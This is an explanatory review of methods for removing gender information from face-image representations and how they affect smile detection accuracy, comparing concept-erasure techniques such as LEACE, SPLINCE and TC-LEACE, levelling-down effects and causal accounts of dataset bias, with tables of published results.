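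The expression in many of the edited faces looked unchanged to the researchers, but the classifier sometimes switched its label between "smiling" and "not smiling". This happened with edits to youth, blond hair, makeup and beard shadow. The effect was strongest for faces that the classifier had originally labeled with low confidence. The researchers judged the expressions themselves and left a test with a large group of people to future work, so the edits may have slightly changed the area around the mouth. Some vectors also stayed entangled with other features despite the balancing. For instance, the makeup vector sometimes changed hair length or added or removed a beard.

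The classifier's errors on real photographs also fit the explanation that it treats a feminine appearance as weak evidence of a smile. It wrongly detected a smile in 16.5% of unsmiling women and 11.9% of unsmiling men, and it missed the smile in 5.0% of smiling women and 11.2% of smiling men.

A lower smile score after a gender edit can therefore mean that the mouth changed, that the classifier reacted to the change in gender, or both. The remaining 0.04 in the measurements by Doubinsky and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. Human ratings of the edited mouths would help distinguish these causes.

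Another approach is to specify for the editor which related attributes to preserve. *Gender Slopes* (2020), which tests classifiers by changing gender or race in a photograph, holds attributes such as an open mouth constant during the edit. This protects the attributes the developer lists, but an open mouth is not the same as a smile, so holding one constant does not fully preserve the other.

### Translating faces into a "fair" version

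Image editing can also be the removal method itself. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, trained a network to turn each CelebA photograph into a "fair" one, so people can see what the method changes. The attribute to predict was "attractive", a stand-in for being invited to a job interview in the world of fame.

They enforced equality of opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns positive examples: a classifier should recognize the same share of attractive men as of attractive women. The network subtracts a residual image from the original, and training minimizes

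prediction loss + λ₁ × change to the image + λ₂ × [ HSIC(fair image, gender) − HSIC(residual, gender) ]

HSIC, the measure of dependence that Obliviator also uses, is calculated here only among people labelled attractive. The last term pushes signs of gender out of the fair image and into the residual. The minimum error under demographic parity does not apply to this criterion.

The visible changes were mostly around the lips and eyes. The network coloured men's lips, apparently because lipstick is so common among the women in CelebA. It often did the same to women who wore no prominent lipstick.

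Quadrianto and colleagues measured the effect by training a new classifier on the translated photographs and testing it on 20,000 images. They also ran the method on lists of 38 CelebA labels instead of pictures.

| Input | Accuracy | Attractive women recognized | Attractive men recognized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80.6% | 90.8% | 57.0% | 33.8 points |
| Translated, λ₂ = 1 | 79.4% | 85.2% | 61.4% | 23.8 points |
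| Translated, λ₂ = 10 | 80.3% | 85.6% | 62.7% | 22.8 points |
| Translated, λ₂ = 10, different HSIC estimate | 80.2% | 84.3% | 65.6% | 18.7 points |
| Original label lists | 79.1% | 90.8% | 50.9% | 39.9 points |
| Translated label lists | 75.9% | 87.2% | 74.8% | 12.4 points |

For photographs, overall accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points, and the smallest drop is about as large as the sampling error. The changes for men and women were larger and went in opposite directions, which the overall figure doesn't show. The share of attractive men that the classifier recognized rose by up to 8.6 points, while the share of attractive women it recognized fell by up to 6.5 points.

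The label lists show how the method improved results for men. The classifier rated 647 attractive men as unattractive before the translation and as attractive afterwards. The translation added the label "heavy makeup" to 641 of them and "wearing lipstick" to 639, and removed "five o'clock shadow" from 215. These changes made the men's labels more like those of the women whom annotators had called attractive.

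Quadrianto and colleagues attribute the lower recognition of attractive women to the lip changes in women without prominent lipstick. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by restoring only the lips and measuring the classifier again. They also did not measure smile detection on the translated faces. Recolouring would do little harm if it left the corners of the mouth and the teeth visible, and more if it blurred them. The experiment shows that a fairness method can alter the part of the face most important for smiles, but not that this makes smiles harder to recognize.

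### Removing a smile from the pixels

A simpler linear method shows how widely a smile extends across a photograph. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) modifies principal component analysis (PCA), which approximates data with a limited number of patterns. The modified version finds the best approximation in which two groups have the same average. It first removes variation along the line joining the two group averages, as mean projection does, and then applies ordinary PCA to what remains.

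They applied it directly to the brightness values of greyscale CelebA images, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. The attributes they removed included glasses, beards, moustaches and smiles, but not gender. When they removed glasses, something resembling a pair appeared on the faces, so viewers could hardly tell who had originally worn them. The faces otherwise stayed fairly similar to the originals. Removing smiles also hid the attribute, but it distorted the whole face more and left it less like the original.

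Kleindessner and colleagues don't explain why removal affects glasses and smiles differently, but the average faces suggest a reason. Glasses change a small area around the eyes. A smile changes the mouth, the cheeks and often the eyes, so the average smiling face differs from the average unsmiling one in many places. In CelebA, the two averages also differ in features such as hair and makeup, which make up the gender component of White's smile vector.

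The comparison is based on looking at sample images, and the experiment removes the smile, whereas a fairness method would remove gender. Still, the comparison suggests that the smile extends beyond any single region that a gender-removal method could easily leave alone.

### Hiding parts of the image

Masking the parts of a photograph that reveal gender, instead of editing them, deletes everything in the covered region. The mouth area shows the smile as well as lipstick and beard shadow, which reveal gender, so a mask cannot hide those cues without hiding the smile too. A linear method can in principle be more selective, deleting one combination of the numbers that describe the mouth and keeping another.

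Gender cues are also too widespread for a mask to cover them all. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict the gender label from altered photographs in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of input.

| What the classifier received | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.934 |
| Background, with the person's outline filled in | 0.796 |
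| Outline of the person only | 0.748 |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| Position of the body's joints | 0.648 |
| Average red, green and blue of the whole image | 0.580 |

Even average colour gives some information about gender, probably because many of the photographs of men show grassy sports fields. Meister and colleagues also trained an adversarial method to hide gender by removing pixels. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% belonged to the background and 23.2% to the person. They conclude that removing gender from such a dataset inevitably removes information that object recognition needs.

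CelebA faces are close-up portraits with much less background, so the COCO figures don't transfer directly. But smiling is a similarly weak gender cue. Predicting gender only from whether each CelebA face is smiling would give an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.13/2, or about 0.565, nearly as high as predicting it from average colour in COCO. A method that removes every cue of this strength has to remove the smile too.

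Developers can instead tell the masking program which information to spare. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression*, presented such a method at the AAAI conference in 2026. It trains one network to find the regions to mask by minimizing

gender loss − target loss

The minus sign rewards the network for predicting gender well and the target badly, which pushes it towards regions that reveal only gender. A second network then learns the target from a mix of masked and unmasked features.

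Huang and colleagues show why the target loss is necessary with an example where hair colour is the target. With the gender loss alone, the mask covered the hair, which reveals gender but is also the only place to see hair colour. When they added the target loss, the mask mostly moved to other regions. They did not test smiling, but there the target loss should move the mask away from the mouth, which would leave lipstick and beard shadow visible.

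The complete method raised accuracy on hair colour from 90.2% to 92.3% and lowered the average difference in error rates between men and women from 0.28 to 0.12. The method combines the mask with separate attention settings for different combinations of gender and hair colour, so these improvements are not due to the mask alone. The settings account for 1.5 of the 2.1 points gained in accuracy. The method also does not remove gender, because the second network still receives unmasked features and is trained partly to predict gender. Men and women still received positive predictions at rates 10 points apart.

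## When the loss does harm, and to whom

Removing gender can lower a smile detector's accuracy in one setting and raise it in another. The result depends on how strong the correlation between smiling and gender is, what causes it, and whether it still holds where people use the detector. A small change in overall accuracy can hide large changes for particular groups, such as smiling women.

### How strong the association is

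Smiling and lipstick differ in more than their association with gender, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that association. In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) varied only the association between the sensitive attribute and the target. They used MPI3D, a set of pictures of small objects on a robot arm, and treated the object's colour, white or red, as the sensitive attribute. They trained a network to encode each picture as 32 numbers from which it could be reconstructed, and penalised any difference between the distributions of these numbers for white and red objects. They did not give the network the target labels, which were the object's shape, its size and the background colour.

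When all four properties were independent, removing colour did almost no harm to the other three. A strong probe identified the object's colour with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 50.7%, down from 93.5% without the penalty. Accuracy on shape and size rose by 4 to 6 points, and accuracy on the background fell by 2.5 points.

The researchers then made shape depend on colour, increasing the association gap from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Accuracy on size and background barely changed, but accuracy on shape fell. As the gap grew, colour also became easier to predict, so the method removed less of it. The error bound implies a loss of accuracy on shape, because if the two colours are equally common, removing colour completely makes the error rate on shape at least half the gap.

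Shen and colleagues also removed gender from a face-recognition network and used the result to predict CelebA labels. Each gap below is twice the limit they list for that label.

| Label | Size of gap | Balanced accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 0.80 | 89.9% | 78.8% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 0.27 | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Blond hair | 0.22 | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| Goatee | 0.15 | 91.9% | 90.6% |
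| Sideburns | 0.14 | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.10 | 91.6% | 94.0% |

The main comparison covers the ten labels that the network predicted best, which do not include smiling. Goatees and sideburns have similar gaps and lost about 1.4 points, but hardly any women have either, so they are an imperfect guide to smiling.

Removing gender completely would reduce accuracy at detecting lipstick more than the lipstick result suggests, limiting balanced accuracy to about 69%. The network exceeded that limit because it removed gender only partially. Neural-network probes could still identify gender in about 75% of cases on another face dataset, and the predicted lipstick rates for men and women still differed by 51 percentage points, down from 89.

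The size of the gap is a better warning than its statistical significance. CelebA has 200,000 images, so even a one-point gap is usually significant, and Liu and colleagues found significant associations between most pairs of its face-component labels.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (NeurIPS 2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues varied the association between the target and the sensitive attribute only in the training data. The target was whether a handwritten digit was even, and the sensitive attribute was whether its background was blue or red. In one training set, 10% of even digits and 90% of odd digits had a blue background, a gap of 0.8. In another, the figures were 1% and 99%. The test set was always balanced.

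All nine models became less accurate and less fair as the association grew. The same happened with census data, where the target was a high income, the sensitive attribute was being under 30, and the gap was about 0.28. A gap of 0.8 did less harm when the sensitive attribute was the position of a small grey box than when it was the whole background. Gender affects most of a face, so it is probably more like the background.

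Two of the nine models were ordinary networks with no fairness correction, so removal can't have caused their losses. These networks had learned a cue that stopped working in the test data. The fairness methods did not fully protect against this. In many cases, their representations revealed the sensitive attribute more clearly than those of the ordinary networks.

### Where people use the detector

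Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that if removal deletes gender information an ordinary model would have kept, the new representation predicts the target less well than the original image does. The proof assumes that the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data.

The proof assumes an idealised model that keeps only information relevant to the target. If such a model keeps gender, gender helps its predictions and will help just as much on new data of the same kind. Deleting gender can help only if its association with the target weakens or disappears when the model is used. Real networks also keep irrelevant information, and the MPI3D experiment with independent properties shows that they can lose it without harm.

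The earlier two-number example gives an idea of the size of the effect, with gender known exactly and a random error in the smile value with a standard deviation of 0.43. Four detectors, all fitted to CelebA's smile rates, treat gender differently:

- The most accurate detector uses gender, reporting a smile above 0.47 for women and above 0.57 for men.
- A detector that ignores gender uses 0.5 for everybody.
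- Linear removal raises men's values by 0.065 and lowers women's by the same amount, then uses 0.5.
- The most accurate detector that satisfies demographic parity uses 0.60 for women and 0.40 for men.

The table gives their accuracy on three test sets: one with CelebA's smile rates, one where half of the men and half of the women smile, and one where the men's and women's rates are swapped.

| Detector | CelebA rates | Balanced | Swapped |
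|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 87.9% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Ignores gender | 87.8% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Linear removal | 87.1% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Demographic parity | 86.5% | 87.1% | 87.8% |

Ignoring gender lowers the score by slightly over 0.1 points on CelebA and raises it by 0.2 on the balanced set. The differences are small because the smile value is clear enough that gender adds little. If the standard deviation were 1, smiles would be much harder to read, and ignoring gender would lower the score by about 0.6 points on CelebA and raise it by 0.7 on the balanced set.

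Linear removal does not benefit from the balanced set in the same way. It raises men's smile scores relative to women's, which improves accuracy only if men smile more than women where the detector is used. A more skewed training set makes the problem worse. Suppose that 70% of the women and 30% of the men smile in training, roughly as in the *SensitiveNets* experiment, and that the test set is balanced. A detector that uses gender then reaches 86.2% accuracy. Ignoring gender raises this to 87.8%, but linear removal lowers it to 85.3%.

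The adversarial method in *SensitiveNets* raised measured accuracy by 0.9 points under similar conditions, so it probably weakened the misleading cue without reversing it. A developer who expects the association to disappear should check that a removal method does not overcorrect.

### Why the association exists

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, distinguish three ways a target can become associated with a group. The groups may differ in how often the target occurs, how it looks, or how annotators label it. For example, women may smile more often than men, a beard may change how a smile looks, and annotators may apply a stricter standard to men's smiles. Selective sampling may also create the association.

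Jones and Glocker argue that the dataset alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, because opposing causal accounts can fit the same data. The developer has to judge which influences are unfair. The fairest detector is then the one that would perform best on a dataset, possibly hypothetical, without those influences.

If women smile more in the photographs the detector will be used on, and the developer does not object to that difference, the detector's output should reflect it. If the difference comes only from how editors chose celebrity pictures, the balanced column is the better guide.

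Biased labels would change the calculation more. Suppose that men and women both smiled in 53.4% of the photographs, but annotators overlooked 24% of men's smiles. The labels would then show a rate of 40.5% for men, as in CelebA. A perfect detector would satisfy demographic parity, and the minimum error of 5.4% would come entirely from smiling men whom the annotators had mislabelled.

Jones and Glocker ran a similar experiment on medical images, using eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. For each, they relabelled 25% of one group's positive training examples as negative, trained disease classifiers and tested them on the correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a classifier told the two groups apart with an AUROC below 0.9. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group.

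A network must be able to recognize men to learn a separate labelling standard for them. Face representations reveal gender clearly, so a smile detector could easily learn a double standard. Hiding gender might prevent this by forcing the network to learn one rule for everybody. However, the medical experiment compared datasets and did not test removing gender. Psychologists have also documented a real difference in smiling between men and women, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

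Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show how the causal structure determines which kind of independence to demand. They start from a predictor whose output would stay the same if a person's gender were different and everything else were equal. Nobody can observe that alternative photograph, so they derive statistical conditions that such a predictor must meet:

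- If the label causes the image, predictions must be independent of gender among people with the same label, which is equalized odds.
- If the image causes the label, and an unobserved common cause links the label to gender, predictions must be independent of gender overall, which is demographic parity.
- If the image causes the label, but the association is purely spurious and comes only from how someone selected the examples, the condition is equalized odds again.

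Smile detection fits the first case, because a person smiles and the camera records it. The part of the image that gender does not affect, such as the shape of the smile itself, is still associated with gender because more women than men smile. That association disappears among smiling faces alone or unsmiling faces alone. A detector that uses only this part of the image therefore satisfies equalized odds but reports more smiles for women.

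"Attractive" is closer to the second case, because annotators choose the label after looking at the picture. In this model, the part of the picture that gender does not affect is independent of gender, so predictions based on that part are also independent of gender.

An annotator who labels a smile is also making a decision, but is trying to report an expression that existed before the picture, whereas attractiveness has no such earlier fact behind it. Social norms may also make women smile more, and this would not fit Veitch and colleagues' model for the first case, which has no direct effect of gender on the label. The conclusion still holds if "everything else equal" includes the smile.

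In one test of the theory, a network predicted whether an Amazon review was about clothing, and the unwanted attribute was the reviewer's sentiment. The product shapes the text, so the label causes the input, as with smiles. The association gap in the training data was −0.4. The ordinary network became much less accurate as the association weakened and then reversed in the test data. A penalty that encouraged equalized odds made the network more robust, but slightly less accurate on data like the training data. A penalty that encouraged full independence made its predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, the opposite of the intended effect.

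In another task, the network predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. Readers judge the text, so the input causes the label, and the penalty that enforces full independence worked better. These results are for text, but they suggest that a developer should not train a smile detector for full independence merely because it is the stricter condition.

### Who bears the errors

The same four detectors show how removal redistributes mistakes. The next table gives the number of errors per 10,000 CelebA faces.

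| Faces | Uses gender | Ignores gender | Linear removal | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 smiling women | 344 | 380 | 483 | 541 |
| 2,500 unsmiling men | 230 | 306 | 390 | 447 |
| 1,700 smiling men | 271 | 208 | 161 | 136 |
| 2,700 unsmiling women | 364 | 331 | 255 | 222 |
| All | 1,209 | 1,225 | 1,289 | 1,346 |

The last detector makes only 11% more errors than the first. But it misses 57% more of the women's smiles and classifies nearly twice as many of the men's neutral faces as smiling. Removing gender reduces errors on smiling men and unsmiling women.

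Whether this shift is unfair depends on the detector's original bias. The ordinary classifier that Denton and colleagues audited missed men's smiles more than twice as often as women's, so a small shift would have reduced men's disadvantage. *SensitiveNets* produced such a shift for smiles, but for "attractive" the shift was too large and left women at a disadvantage.

### Equality by making results worse

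Fairness methods can also close a gap by lowering performance for the group that was doing better, or for everybody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They illustrate it with an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. The hospital can lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more of their cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can equalize the detection rates by raising the threshold for white patients, but this leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patient.

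This happens because an equality measure doesn't specify the level at which the groups should be equal. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the measure. Changing predictions about uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. Raising one group a little and lowering the other therefore loses less accuracy than bringing the worse-off group all the way up. Reports that give only the difference between groups don't show the decline.

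In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found a more severe form of this on CelebA, with the male label as the protected attribute. The table averages their results over 13 labels, including smiling, eyeglasses and hair colours. The recognition rate is the share of positive examples that a classifier detects. Each fairness method has its own baseline.

| Method | Accuracy | Recognition rate, better-off group | Recognition rate, worse-off group | Difference |
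|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one network per label | 92.5% | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 points |
| With a penalty for unequal recognition | 91.1% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 points |
| Baseline, one network for all labels | 91.8% | 72.3% | 57.1% | 15.2 points |
| With adversarial removal of gender | 90.9% | 59.6% | 40.7% | 18.9 points |

The penalty reduced the difference by more than two thirds, but the worse-off group's recognition rate fell by 9 points. The penalty would look successful if judged only by the difference and the 1.4-point loss of accuracy. Adversarial removal lowered both recognition rates and widened the difference. A method that gives men and women separate outputs instead of hiding gender raised both rates but slightly lowered accuracy.

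Zietlow and colleagues attribute the problem to the capacity of modern networks. A large network can fit nearly all of its training images, so its error rate on them is close to zero for both men and women, and a fairness penalty has little to correct. The differences appear on new images, where the network generalizes better for one group. A penalty computed on the training images can't measure that difference, but it can still reduce it by making the network worse overall, because a network that guesses at random treats both groups equally.

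The averages across the 13 labels probably overstate the danger for smiles, because several of those labels are rare or hard to recognize. An ordinary smile classifier trained on only 10,000 images reached 91.6% accuracy in its worse-off group. Zietlow and colleagues don't report how the penalty or adversarial removal affected smiling alone. *SensitiveNets* did test smiling, and recognition fell for women but rose for men.

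### The case for accepting the loss

Lower accuracy is not always an argument against removal. Some of the original accuracy may come from the model using a stereotype, which raises its score when the test set contains the same association. For this reason, Jones and colleagues argue that maximizing accuracy on such a test set may be undesirable.

In the noisy example, if the smile value is between 0.47 and 0.57, the detector that uses gender reports a smile for a woman but not for a man. About 4.5% of faces fall in this range. This rule makes the detector slightly more accurate, but a man with an ambiguous expression could reasonably object that he is being judged by how other men behave.

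This defence justifies only a small part of the loss. Ignoring gender adds 16 errors per 10,000 faces. Requiring demographic parity adds another 121, and those do not come from abandoning a stereotype. The detector that ignores gender already applies the same standard to every face, and it still reports more smiles for women because more of them are smiling. To report smiles at equal rates, a detector has to apply a stricter standard to women than to men.

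The defence of removing gender weakens as smiles become clearer. A perfect detector gains nothing from knowing a person's gender, so none of its accuracy depends on a stereotype, yet demographic parity would still make it misclassify at least 5.4% of faces. A target such as "attractive" is different because there is no independent fact to check the labels against, and the labels may themselves express a stereotype.

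A developer may also want equal prediction rates for their own sake, which makes most sense when a positive prediction brings a benefit. If an employer ranked applicants by how much they smiled, men could lose opportunities because of a social norm that has nothing to do with the job. Equalizing selection rates would then be a reasonable aim, even if it made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

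Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that unequal rates can be a useful warning but doubt that developers can often justify making one group worse off just to equalize a measure. Reddy and colleagues add that when groups do differ, enforcing parity can harm the people it is meant to protect. In the hiring example, the unfairness comes from using smiles to select applicants, not from detecting smiles correctly. The employer could stop using smiles, or set selection rates separately and leave the detector accurate.

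## Ways to remove gender and keep the smile

Any method that satisfies demographic parity has an error of at least 5.4%. A developer can still prevent the extra damage that particular methods cause, or replace parity with a goal that does not force any errors.

### Balancing the data first

If women smile more often than men in the photographs used to fit a removal method, the method removes part of the smile along with gender. The simplest remedy is to fit it on photographs in which men and women smile equally often. White did this by replicating images. In CelebA, leaving out 41% of the unsmiling men (10% of all images) also achieves this balance. Weighting the images differently has the same effect without discarding any.

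A formula from He and colleagues shows why this helps. It splits the covariance that LEACE deletes into parts:

Cov(R, A) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of smiling faces, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances with gender among unsmiling and smiling faces, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average representations of those two groups. The share of men is ρ₀ = 0.48 among unsmiling faces and ρ₁ = 0.35 among smiling ones. The last term points from the average unsmiling face to the average smiling one, so deleting it damages the smile signal. In balanced data, ρ₀ equals ρ₁ and the term is zero.

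In the two-number example, LEACE sets the gender number to zero and leaves every smile value unchanged when it is fitted on balanced data. But the developer loses linear guardedness on ordinary photographs, where a linear probe can still predict gender slightly better than chance.

Balancing also needs enough images of every combination of gender and attribute. Making all four groups the same size keeps 68% of CelebA when the attribute is smiling. For lipstick, it would keep less than 2% at the illustrative rates used earlier, because so few men wear any.

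### Why balanced labels may not be enough

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested balancing on two collections of everyday photographs: COCO, labeled with objects, and imSitu, labeled with actions such as cooking. They discarded images until each label was about equally common for men and women, then trained ordinary recognition networks on the rest. Then they trained another network, the attacker, to guess the person's gender from either the true labels or the recognition network's outputs. Random guessing would be right half of the time.

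| | COCO, all | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from network outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Recognition score (F1) | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing removed nearly all the gender information from the labels but much less from the outputs. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features are the cause. For example, children may appear in many pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men. A network that treats children as a sign of cooking will then report cooking more often for women, even if the training pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking.

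The comparison probably overstates the problem. The attacker used the network's raw scores but only yes/no versions of the true labels, and raw scores can contain more detail about a picture. The lower recognition scores are also at least partly due to the smaller training sets. Still, the experiment shows that balancing the labels does not make a network's outputs independent of gender.

If women who wear makeup smile more often than women who do not, a detector may treat makeup as a sign of smiling, even after the developer has balanced the training data by smiling and gender. The developer could balance the data by makeup too, but only if the images are labeled for it.

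### Preserving the difference between smiling and unsmiling faces

SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, uses the smile labels directly. (Its first version had the name SPLICE.) It looks for a matrix P that meets two constraints:

P × Cov(R, A) = 0

P × Cov(R, Y) = Cov(R, Y)

The condition on A is linear guardedness. The condition on Y keeps the difference between the average smiling face and the average unsmiling face unchanged. SPLINCE uses the matrix P that meets both conditions while changing the representations least. No such matrix exists if the gender difference and the smile difference point in the same direction, because P would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

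In the two-number example, LEACE reduces the distance between the average smile values of smiling and unsmiling faces from 1 to 0.983, and SPLINCE stretches it back to 1 to meet the extra condition. For lipstick, LEACE reduces the distance to 0.35, so SPLINCE stretches it almost threefold. But stretching moves all faces apart by the same factor, so they keep the order they had after LEACE, and men's smile values remain too high relative to women's.

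A linear detector retrained without regularization therefore gains nothing from SPLINCE, as Holstege and colleagues proved. Chest X-ray experiments by He and colleagues confirmed this, with retrained linear classifiers differing by at most 0.009 AUROC between SPLINCE and LEACE.

Regularization changes this because it penalizes large weights. After LEACE, a lipstick detector needs large weights to use the small remaining distance. Smaller weights are enough after SPLINCE, so the detector can use the lipstick signal with a smaller penalty.

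Holstege and colleagues tested regularized classifiers on short biographies, removing gender and predicting whether the person was a professor. They varied how often "professor" coincided with "male" in the training data, but the test set had no association between the two. When the labels agreed in 90% of training cases, an association gap of 0.8, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the target, and spectral removal kept 0.1%. SPLINCE kept all of it. Its accuracy advantage grew as the association became stronger, but disappeared as the researchers weakened the regularization.

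SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE also disappeared on the full set of biographies, which covers 28 professions and keeps their natural associations with gender. Retrained classifiers reached 81.6% accuracy after either method. The association between smiling and gender is weak too, so SPLINCE would probably make little difference to smile detection.

A method that preserves a covariance can still change a model's behaviour. In the experiment with language models that were not retrained, factual gender originally multiplied Llama 2 7B's odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. SPLINCE raised this factor to 24.3, while LEACE lowered it to 12.1, which was closer to the original. In Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE, so SPLINCE was closer.

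### Keeping glasses while removing smiles

Holstege and colleagues also applied SPLINCE to CelebA pixels, with smiling as the attribute to remove and glasses as the target. They selected 10,000 images in which the two labels agreed 90% of the time, so most smiling people wore glasses and most unsmiling people did not. They reduced the images to 50 × 50 greyscale pixels.

SPLINCE exaggerated the difference between people with and without glasses. On average, it strongly darkened the glasses of unsmiling people and lightened the area around the eyes of smiling people without glasses.

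The formula for cross-group pairs predicts this pattern. Glasses are rarer among the unsmiling faces in this sample. To make the averages equal while keeping the glasses signal, the method has to make unsmiling faces look more like faces with glasses and smiling faces less like them. If the same method removed gender while keeping the smile signal, it would have to make men look more smiling and women less so.

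The researchers judged the pictures by eye and did not test a glasses detector on them. The association was also far stronger than the one between gender and smiling.

### Removing gender among faces with the same expression

Balancing and SPLINCE both try to protect the smile while fitting one removal method for everybody. Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), from He and colleagues, changes the goal instead. It equalizes the average representations of men and women separately among smiling faces and among unsmiling ones:

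R' = R − Σ^(1/2) P_C Σ^(−1/2) (R − μ)

This is the LEACE formula with a different projection. In LEACE, P projects onto the overall covariance with gender, while P_C projects onto the span of c₀ and c₁, the covariances within each expression, after whitening. TC-LEACE therefore removes up to two directions where LEACE removes one, and its projection leaves out the term that comes from women smiling more often.

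The developer needs both labels to fit the formula. Afterwards, the same formula applies to every new face, without labels.

Gender remains predictable through the smile. He and colleagues show that the remaining covariance is

Cov(R', A) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(R', Y)

For CelebA, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is about −0.13, so a representation that still reveals smiles also reveals gender to the extent that smiling does, with an AUROC of about 0.565. He et al. call predicting gender this way "imputation" and distinguish it from information about gender that the representation adds.

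In the two-number example with noise in the smile value, TC-LEACE deletes the gender number and leaves the smile value unchanged. A retrained linear detector is then essentially the detector that ignores gender, and it makes 1,225 errors per 10,000 CelebA faces, compared with 1,289 after LEACE.

Across the 85 pairs of CelebA labels, TC-LEACE reduced the average cross-group loss of linear detectors from 0.011–0.014 AUROC to 0.004–0.007. Nearly all of the gain came from the most strongly associated third of pairs, where TC-LEACE recovered about two thirds of the loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, by less than 0.001, probably because it removes an extra direction.

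The overall improvement failed the test that He and colleagues had specified in advance. The p-values for the four encoders were between 0.014 and 0.039 before correction for multiple tests and between 0.056 and 0.109 afterwards. The average included many weakly associated pairs that had little room to improve, so the result does not contradict the improvement in the most strongly associated third. But the researchers had not planned a separate test for that third, so the evidence for that improvement is weaker.

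The gain for smiling and male would be small, because the predicted loss from LEACE is about 0.006 AUROC. The closest pair in the experiment, open mouth and male, was in the middle third.

Neural networks can still detect gender after TC-LEACE. Among faces with the same target label, they predicted the removed attribute with an AUROC of at least 0.85, nearly as well as after LEACE. A developer worried about such attacks would need a nonlinear method that removes gender among faces with the same target label. He and colleagues do not provide one, and MANCE++ and similar nonlinear erasers aim to remove it across the whole population instead.

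### A stronger association in chest X-rays

He and colleagues also tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The target was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube. Doctors use chest tubes to treat the condition, so a visible tube reveals part of a patient's medical history. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, an association gap of about 0.77.

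The table gives the AUROCs with RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The two middle rows compare images of pneumothorax with images that show neither pneumothorax nor a tube.

| | Before removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax with a tube, linear detector | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
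| Pneumothorax without a tube, linear detector | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Attack on tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attack on tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the accuracy that the linear detector lost with LEACE. The largest difference was for patients who already had a tube. Most images with a tube show pneumothorax, so LEACE lowers their pneumothorax scores to make the average score the same with and without a tube. The detector then had difficulty recognizing the condition in the treated patients.

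Part of the original accuracy came from using the tube as a shortcut, and a hospital might not want to preserve that shortcut. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube, so it preserved more than just the shortcut.

The attack on all patients makes TC-LEACE look less private than LEACE, because the tube is easier to predict after TC-LEACE. Most of that difference comes from the diagnosis, which the hospital intended to share. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube is about equally detectable after either method.

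After LEACE, a neural network could still find the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The hospital would also have missed this remaining leak if it had relied on two common checks. A linear probe tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the attack on all patients reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

TC-LEACE needs enough examples in each group. The representation has 768 numbers, but only about 100 images with a tube and no pneumothorax were available for fitting. Among images without pneumothorax, a linear attack detected the tube somewhat better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). CelebA has tens of thousands of images in each gender-by-smile group, so sample size should not be a problem for smiles. It could be a problem for lipstick, because fewer than a thousand men wear it at the illustrative rate.

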